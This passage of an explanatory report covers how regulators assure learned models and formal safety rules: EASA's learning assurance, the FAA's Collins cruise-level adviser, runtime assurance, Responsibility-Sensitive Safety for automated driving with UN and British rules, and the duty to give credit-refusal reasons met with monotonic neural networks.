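Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The code that runs a network consists mostly of a few loops that multiply and add, and any input runs all of them. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network hasn't learned something dangerous. Nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement, either. DO-333 doesn't solve the problem. A verifier can prove that an ACAS Xu network has property 3, but ten such properties are far from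 a complete list of what the network should do.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is called "learning assurance", and it shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would also perform adequately on data it had never seen. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in 2024, is the most complete final version of this approach that the agency has issued. The levels in the title describe how much the AI does and are separate from assurance levels A to D. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human involvement.

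Learning assurance consists of all the planned steps a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must generalise well enough and be robust enough for its intended use.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, and up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds another V for the learned model, which makes a W. In the added V, the developer collects data, trains a model and verifies it on ordinary computers, then implements it on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because the same model may give slightly different results there. One of EASA's objectives is for the developer to show that this move doesn't make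 the model worse.

Other objectives require the developer to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, check the data against that definition, and keep records linking each version of the model to the data used to develop it. The developer must also measure performance on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, and show that the model handles noise, small changes to its inputs and unusual situations.

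The objective closest to a provable guarantee is the one that calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". These are limits on how often the model will be wrong on new data. A standard way to get one is to test the finished model on n examples that played no part in training or choosing it. If the model is wrong on a share e of them, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

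With 10,000 examples and an observed error rate of 1%, the bound is about 2.2%. With a million examples, it falls to about 1.1%. A hundred times as much data makes the margin between the observed rate and the bound only ten times smaller. Tighter formulas exist for very low error rates, including the rule of three for a run with no errors. Theorists can also derive bounds from the training data and the complexity of the network, but for large networks these often exceed 100%, which makes them useless.

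The formula is a theorem, but it assumes that the developer drew the test examples at random from the conditions the model will meet in use. EASA's data requirements exist partly to make that assumption believable. Even if the assumption holds, the formula bounds only the average error rate. A model that helps pilots land could have an error rate of 1% because it fails at every landing on one particular runway. A verifier's proof, in contrast, covers every input in a region, however rare.

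EASA tried to make these objectives more concrete through MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project studied methods for showing generalisation, robustness and data completeness. But EASA's guidance still leaves much of the choice of method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives.

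### Where formal proof comes in

A developer may offer a proof about a learned model as part of its evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks, runtime monitors, and automatically generated tests among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable ways to comply. None of the objectives they describe requires a proof.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's objectives more strictly, as including verifying the model's requirements "against a formal specification". This may not require proof, because a developer can have a formal specification and still only run tests against it, as with the car standard ISO 26262.

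Proof is probably most useful for the robustness objective. A verifier can show that no small change to a given input alters the output, and for a network with few inputs it may be able to cover a large part of the operating range. Proof can't replace the generalisation bound for a camera-based model, because nobody can specify the right answer for every image. The developer also needs a precise description of the inputs to cover. The talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* presents formal verification as a promising way to comply, but identifies this description as a central difficulty.

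EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards push some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write down the rules or logic. Its demand for explanations may also push developers towards models that are easier to interpret, although they can instead explain an existing network with add-on techniques, such as heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that influenced an answer.

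### What EASA has adopted so far

The 2024 guidance is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project by writing conditions for that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts with a general framework that responds to the EU AI Act. The agency then intends to adapt the rules for specific areas, including aircraft design, maintenance, pilot licensing and air traffic control. The plan lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that may need amending.

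EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace (2025), EASA opened it to public comment for three months. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards these area-specific requirements.

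EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, symbolic AI, and systems that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA still presented both documents to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities as proposals (EASA, 2026). The agency has therefore described in detail what it wants, but as of September manufacturers had no adopted rule to follow for learned models.

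### Limits that keep the evidence valid

The evidence for a learned model applies only to one version of it, on one type of equipment and in certain conditions. Both authorities have therefore restricted what developers can do.

EASA's 2024 guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the developer must finish the training before the model goes on an aircraft. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use, and plans to approve only learned AI at first. A system that kept adapting in flight could soon differ from the one the developer tested.

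The developer also has to declare the conditions in which the model works. EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned model inside it, which has to be more detailed. For a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway, the operational domain might include daylight approaches in light rain. The model's operational design domain would add the range of image brightness, the size of the runway in pixels, and how often different combinations occur. This more detailed domain helps the developer decide which data to collect and gives a verifier a region to search. The developer also has to define how the model should behave on unfamiliar data outside that region.

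The hardware and software that run the model must stay consistent with those the developer validated. If the developer changes either, it has to work out which evidence is no longer valid, and the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. Industry has worried about such changes for years. One question behind a 2020 report from AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, was how much retraining a network would need after a change to its sensors or structure.

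A fast verifier can repeat the proofs after such a change, but it helps less with the rest of the evidence. For example, if a new camera produces slightly different images, the developer may have to collect and label new data, which a verifier cannot help with.

EASA's September 2026 paper tells authorities to ask how a company will detect worsening performance, incidents, misuse and "data drift", a gradual change in the model's inputs, after approval. Aircraft may also have to record data about the model's behavior so that investigators can study an accident.

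The most important restriction is EASA's decision not to accept learned components at assurance levels A or B at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods, and report that EASA will revisit it as methods improve. The restriction probably still stands, because EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes new techniques and more autonomous uses but no change to the permitted levels. The industry standard now in preparation also stops at level C. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned models for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

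Formal proof would add most at levels A and B, where testing can't establish the required reliability, but EASA doesn't yet accept learned models at those levels, with or without a proof. At levels C and D, a developer can often do without a proof.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA began with individual products instead of a general framework. A company proposes a product and agrees with the FAA on how to show that the product meets the existing rules. They record this agreement in a document called an issue paper.

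Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests good cruising altitudes to the pilot. Finding them the usual way takes a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead, much as the ACAS Xu engineers replaced a large table with networks.

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. It only makes recommendations, which the pilot can follow or ignore, so it falls under level D. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a learned model needs with little risk to flights. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also recommends starting with narrow, less critical uses and expanding as confidence grows.

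Collins sent the FAA a white paper with three main kinds of information:

- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain
- the data and how Collins collected and selected them, as well as the training procedure and tools
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper that records it. The method applies to the FAA's minimum standards for several types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof among the evidence. They think the project shows that companies can certify learned models under existing processes. One of them, Darren Cofer, works at Collins, so this is partly the company's view of its own project.

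The case does show that a regulator can agree on evidence for a neural network without a special law. The FAA made no exceptions for Collins's use of AI, but level D already required little, because it leaves out the hardest parts of DO-178C. The developer tests the software against its general requirements, but doesn't have to trace the code to detailed requirements or measure how much of the code the tests run. Those two steps don't work for neural networks.

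If the original algorithm can calculate a good altitude for any flight, engineers can use it to produce as many correct answers as they want for training and testing the adviser. The ACAS Xu networks share this advantage, which many learned models lack. So it is hard to tell from this case how the FAA would treat a learned model with a harder task, even at the same level.

### A dispute over what counts as evidence

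Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one set of rules. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States write many of the industry's standards. Since 2019, their joint committee has been working on a standard for learned models, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The FAA and EASA could each accept it as a way to comply with their own rules, as they did with DO-178C.

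*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's slides for a 2025 FAA meeting, describes a first edition limited to models that learn from examples with known answers and don't change in use. That edition covers nothing above level C, and there is no agreement yet on what to require at levels A and B. Reinforcement learning is left for a second edition.

The first ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments for the committee to address. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples should follow in mid-2027. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rules.

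The FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a model and too little on the model that ends up on the aircraft. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for several measurable characteristics of the finished model and show that it meets them. These include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how confident the developer can be in those outputs, how large the model's errors are likely to be on new data, and how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The developer also has to show how the model behaves outside its operational design domain and that the data cover all valid inputs.

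The FAA has a point, because evidence about the development process is usually weak, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for conventional software. Two companies can follow the same steps and end up with very different models, especially if one has better data.

The regulator also needs to know how the company collected its data and kept the test examples separate, because a low error rate means little if the test examples came from the wrong airports or if the developer had already used them to choose between models. The committee's slides include both rules for development and a requirement that the model reach set performance thresholds. The disagreement is therefore largely about emphasis, though it could still force companies to certify the same product twice.

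Formal proof fits the FAA's position better because a verifier checks the finished network, and its result doesn't depend on the training process. A verifier could also prove how sensitive the network is to small input changes, which is one of the characteristics on the FAA's list. But most of the others are statistical, so even a regulator that adopted the whole list would mainly be asking for measurements.

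### Runtime assurance

A manufacturer can also avoid proving much about the learned model by using runtime assurance, in which a simple component monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary. The usual design adds three parts to the learned model: a runtime monitor, a fallback controller that engineers can verify by conventional means, and a switch between the learned model and the fallback. ASTM International, another standards body, publishes standard F3269 for using this design on aircraft.

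To see how a guarantee could work, suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone over flat ground, and the drone must never go below 100 metres. Under the autopilot, the drone can descend at no more than 15 metres per second. The fallback controller levels the drone off and then climbs, and engineers have proved that the drone never loses more than 40 metres during this manoeuvre. The monitor checks the altitude once a second.

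The autopilot could descend up to 15 metres before the next check, and the drone could lose up to 40 more while the fallback takes over. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback whenever the altitude is below 100 + 15 + 40 = 155 metres. If the drone is at 155 metres or higher at one check, it will be at 140 metres or higher at the next, which leaves the fallback enough room to keep it from dropping below 100. This holds at every check, so the drone does not drop below the limit, whatever the autopilot does.

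This argument doesn't depend on how many parameters the autopilot has or how the company trained it. The company could replace the autopilot with a new version without redoing the proof, as long as the drone's maximum rate of descent stays the same. That makes runtime assurance attractive for models too large to verify.

The guarantee covers only the altitude limit, so the drone could still fly to the wrong city or run out of power. It also holds only if the altimeter is accurate, the proven limit of 40 metres is correct, and the switch works. If the wind can push the drone down faster than engineers assumed, 155 metres may be too low. A wider margin would help, but the fallback would then take over more often, and the drone would gain little from the learned autopilot if the fallback flew it most of the time.

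Some tasks have no obvious monitor or fallback. If a model looks for a runway in camera images, a simple program can't tell whether it found the right one unless the aircraft has independent information, such as a satellite position. For collision avoidance, doing nothing is not a safe fallback. In 2020, AVSI asked whether this kind of monitor would work for all machine learning, and it may well not work for tasks like these. A pilot can sometimes act as the monitor, as with the Collins adviser, but EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The pilot needs time, training and a clear way to take over.

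Engineers have a better option for ACAS X because the original tables exist. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called a Safety Net, which keeps the memory savings of a neural network while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. For example, engineers could compare the network with every entry in the table before installation and store the table's values for the entries it gets wrong. The aircraft would check this short list first and use the network only if it found nothing there. The result would match the table at every entry, but engineers would still have to deal with points between entries and any bad advice in the table.

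Aviation rules often let engineers accept a lower assurance level for a component if an independent one can catch its failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's initial policy limits this for learned components, which get no reduction simply for being part of a larger system and have to meet every requirement of their assigned level. A manufacturer that puts a verified fallback next to a learned model may therefore have to pay for both the fallback and full learning assurance.

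## A formal safety rule for automated driving

A company that wants to put driverless cars on the road has to show that they are safe enough, and the obvious evidence is a long record without serious crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculates how long that record would have to be. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's true death rate matched the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

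Measuring injuries takes far fewer miles than measuring deaths. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives only about 4 million miles. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles of driving up to January 2025, Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. This is good evidence about injuries, but the distance is about a fifth of RAND's minimum for deaths.

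Fleets have also grown. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, China and the United States together had 8,000 driverless taxis in 2025. At the pace RAND assumed, a fleet that size would cover 275 million miles in about eight weeks. But a regulator has to decide before a large fleet is on the road, and the miles are evidence only about the software that drove them.

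Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made this second point in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and thought the public would accept driverless cars only if they were about a thousand times safer than human drivers. They set a target of one death per billion hours and estimated that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles of test driving, though the statistical rule of three gives 90 billion. The company would have to repeat the test driving if it changed even one line of the planning software.

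They also argued that simulation doesn't solve the problem. A simulator may accurately predict one driving program's crash rate but not another's, because the second program might do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead proposed a mathematical rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and wanted industry and regulators to adopt it. RSS expresses five common-sense rules as formulas. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

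For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if that is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car applies after that
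- b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car

The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. Before the rear car's brakes come on, it speeds up to v_r + a·ρ and travels v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 metres. It needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) metres to stop. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances.

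Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40 metres, which is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. With b_min = 6 m/s², the gap falls to 22 metres.

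The table changes one value at a time. The last column shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum safe gap.

| Change to the example | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m | 2,670 |
| Front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
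| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 73 m | 920 |

The mathematics is equally correct in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. Setting b_min at 6 allows much more traffic, but if a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 4, in the worst case that car would hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h. How much of this risk to accept so that a road can carry more cars is a policy decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, which could differ between robots and people and between dry, wet and icy roads.

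The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumptions that a driving-safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but doesn't set numerical values for them.

### What the proof shows

Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

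The proof that such a car never hits the one in front works by induction, much like the argument for the drone that had to stay above 100 metres. The cars start with a safe gap, which must become unsafe before they can collide. When it first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough to avoid a collision in the worst case. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument then applies again.

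Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended this to roads with several lanes by defining a safe sideways distance as well. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever safe distance they lost last determines how they must respond. For example, if a car drifts towards another that is already alongside, it has to stop drifting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all cars on such a road respond properly, none collide. They also gave definitions for junctions, where cars follow routes that cross.

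RSS guarantees that a car following it will never cause a crash, where causing a crash means failing to respond properly to a dangerous situation. The car can still be in a crash, because in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, it can't stop one of them from swerving into it. The guarantee is partly true by definition, since a car that always responds properly can't be to blame. Beyond that, the proof shows that proper responses to different cars on the same road never conflict, and that they prevent all crashes if everyone follows them.

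A proof cannot show whether this definition of blame matches what a court or the public would decide. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving in RSS depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that the RSS rules are not written in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences with logical tools.

Others have since filled part of that gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. Its method also translates the formal model into Python code for simulations while preserving the proof. If a simulation of an unproved version produces a collision, engineers can translate that counterexample back to the formal model. The proof covers only movement along the lane, the easiest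 part of RSS.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the world. The rear car's brakes must deliver b_min, and the front car must not roll backwards or slow down faster than b_max. A car that drives into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it, so a car following 40 metres behind might hit it without breaking any rule. Above all, the car must accurately measure the positions and speeds of other road users.

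### A learned planner inside a fixed rule

RSS does not specify how a car decides when to overtake or change lanes, so a developer can use a learned model for that. In Mobileye's design, a learned planner scores manoeuvres such as "follow this car" or "overtake on the left" by how well they are likely to turn out. RSS then limits the acceleration the planner may use. Each nearby car sets a maximum, and the lowest one applies.

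This is a form of the runtime assurance used in aircraft, usually with braking as the fallback, so retraining the planner doesn't require a new proof. This addresses the complaint about having to restart the test miles.

The weakness is perception, because the filter needs positions and speeds that come largely from learned models interpreting camera images and other sensor data. In the example above, suppose the car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is really 20. The formula then gives a safe gap of 35 metres, which is 5 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin for errors like this if they know how large the errors get, but a margin doesn't help if the model misses a pedestrian completely.

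Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replied that a company can test sensing on recorded data because sensing, unlike planning, barely depends on how other drivers react to the car. They also proposed using at least two independent sensing subsystems, each able to detect any object, and estimated that about 100,000 hours of data would then be enough to test whether the system meets their target of one death per billion hours.

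Using two independent subsystems reduces the testing required because their failure probabilities multiply. If each fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a subsystem fails no more often than once in 32,000 hours takes roughly 95,000 hours without a failure. But this works only if the failures are independent, and heavy fog can blind several kinds of sensor at once. Checking directly that joint failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours of data. A car needs both the proof about planning and the statistical argument about perception, but the statistical argument is therefore much weaker.

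*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites a version of RSS called PURSS that accounts for uncertainty in perception, and work that calibrates RSS against recordings of ordinary driving.

### Caution and traffic flow

A safety rule based on worst cases can make cars too cautious to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a car that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust would block traffic in most societies. Traffic also couldn't flow normally if each car had to assume that the one in front could stop instantly. They proposed assuming only reasonable behavior from other drivers, and letting robots use their faster responses and better braking to keep shorter gaps. In the table, cutting the response time from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds shortens the gap from 73 to 40 metres.

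This helps, but human drivers may still cut into a 40-metre gap. Under RSS, the driver who does so may be at fault, but the car behind and the traffic following it still have to slow down. One response to an earlier British call for evidence raised the concern that overly cautious automated cars might provoke people to drive more aggressively.

The test results for RSS provide little evidence about this problem. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* reports that RSS covers about 99% of the accident scenarios listed by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and gave suitable results in tests on 37 accidents. These results show that the rule applies to most kinds of crash, but they don't measure how often cars that follow it would crash or how much they would slow traffic.

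### The UN's earlier formulas

Lawmakers have tried something similar to RSS, but only for easy driving conditions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. Text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a later version raised it to 130 km/h.

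Slides by a European Commission researcher, published by SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving, show that the regulation set a minimum following distance and a formula for cars that cut in. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than

u/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds

where u is the speed at which it is closing in, in metres per second. The 6 stands for braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the automated car must avoid a crash if it has more than 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. An engineer can test this directly, and a court could apply it after a crash.

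The regulation also includes two mathematical models of a careful driver. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that these models distinguish crashes the system should prevent from those it can't. They think a regulation should set the performance a vehicle must reach, not how it operates. This is a reasonable objection to writing RSS into law, because a fixed following distance could rule out a car that stays safe in some other way.

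In simulated replays of near-crashes in which one car cut in on another, one driver model generally reacted later than human drivers, and the other reacted much earlier. A formula in a regulation is easy to check, but it can still describe careful driving poorly.

### The new UN regulations

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case showing that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case.

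Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, finds no numerical performance requirements in it. The draft does require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is close to the RSS guarantee, but RSS defines "cause" with formulas, while the UN text leaves it to investigation. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer whose car crashed during testing would have to analyse the root cause. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the problem.

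Manufacturers must still combine track tests, road tests and simulations, and show that the simulations are credible. They must also monitor their cars in use and report safety problems. There is no general limit on roads, weather or speed, but each manufacturer has to describe its system's operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting.

A manufacturer could probably use RSS as part of its safety case. Britain proposed a clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that would let manufacturers compare their system with a model of a careful driver or with a list of careful behaviors. A later proposal for the same document adds that no single approach is presumed better. A proof about planning could support such a comparison, but two manufacturers could choose very different values for b_min and b_max,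 and each authority would have to judge whether those values were reasonable.

The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the older one, from 1958, accept one another's approvals. A notice dated 30 July gave these countries six months to object to the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, or at least 13 of the 62. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, though UN officials expected it to be by the end of January.

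The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how much of the text to put into its own law. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on whether the text conflicts with existing US standards. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own cars. A formula like the one in RSS would fit that system better than a safety case, at least in form.

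### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026, the government proposed to set the standard at exactly the level of those drivers and to judge vehicles by their behavior, such as how well they control their movements, anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules.

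The government chose behaviors partly because officials can test them. British agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use to test human drivers. But the consultation found no clear definition of "careful and competent" driving, and members of the public often considered the phrase ambiguous. RSS would at least make part of its meaning precise. Some supported a higher standard, but companies objected that nobody could define or measure it.

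British approval would combine this test with the UN's safety case, since the government plans to assess vehicles against the UN regulation first. The draft principles also require a car to stay within the limits of its authorisation, which depend on geography and what the vehicle can do, but they set no national limit on speed or weather. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027. Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles* reports that a pilot programme began in May to gather evidence from real operations.

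China may end up with the most detailed rules of the three. It led the drafting of the core of the UN text under the 1998 agreement and shared its own test data, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June 2026, its industry ministry was still preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their approved conditions. These standards will build on the UN text, adding more detailed technical requirements and rules on training users.

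A Chinese delegate had already described the national regulation in similar terms in January, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The ministry's June announcement mentioned neither a formula like RSS nor specific limits on roads, weather or speed. More detailed requirements could mean fixed tests, numerical limits or both. To set a numerical limit on following distance, China would have to choose values for the same assumptions about braking and response time.

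## Credit scoring models built to satisfy the duty to give reasons

A lender in the United States that refuses someone a loan has to tell them why. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements the Act. Neither requires a mathematical proof. But Equifax, a large American credit bureau, decided it couldn't give good reasons for an ordinary neural network's scores, so it built networks with a provable property instead.

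### What lenders have to tell applicants

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that a lender cannot simply explain that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

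The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal factor. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. It can choose its own method for picking the reasons if the results are similar to those of two example methods. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

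*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes of the notices. Having to explain their decisions should make lenders less likely to discriminate, and the explanations should let applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on credit decisions made by complex algorithms, issued in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 circular, which stated that the duty applies in full to such decisions, was withdrawn on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. A new rule also removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues point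 out that none of this changed the duty to give reasons or its official interpretation, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants accurate reasons.

### Why an ordinary network gives bad reasons

Lenders have long used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the applicant's factors by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Reasons are easy to find with this method. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's value from the best possible value and multiplies the difference by the weight. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

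This can go wrong with a neural network. Suppose a network uses two factors, both between 0 and 1: p, the share of past payments that the applicant made on time, and u, the share of her credit limit that she hasn't used. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2p + u − 1)

h₂ = max(0, p + 3u − 2)

score = 600 + 100·h₁ − 50·h₂

An applicant with p = 0.5 and u = 0.6 scores 645. If she pays off all her debts, u rises to 1 and her score falls to 625. Her score would be highest, at 650, with u = 0.5, but for someone with p = 0.8 the best u is 0.4. A notice could truthfully list "unused credit" as a factor that cost her 5 points. She would probably take this as advice to pay off debt, which would lower her score.

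A real network has dozens of factors, and the best value of each can depend on all the others. According to the Equifax patent *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (Turner, Jordan and Joshua, 2020), it is infeasible to search for these values for millions of consumers while a scoring system is running. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports perverse results in a test on loan data from the Spanish bank Sabadell, where unconstrained models sometimes gave people a better score for having spent more days in default.

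A lender could instead explain the network with a simpler model that imitates it. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a 30-factor network and a logistic regression. The two models gave different reasons, or the same reasons in a different order, for 95% of consumers. For people the network scored at 400, the simpler model's scores ranged from 348 to 563. McBurnett and colleagues work for Equifax, which sells the alternative, and they concede that a more elaborate imitation might do better. Still, the regulation requires the factors that the lender actually scored, which an imitation can only estimate.

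### Monotonicity by construction

A score is monotonic in a factor if improving that factor, while the others stay fixed, can never lower the score. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) gives the formal version. If x stands for the constrained factors, with higher values being better, and z for all the others, then

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′

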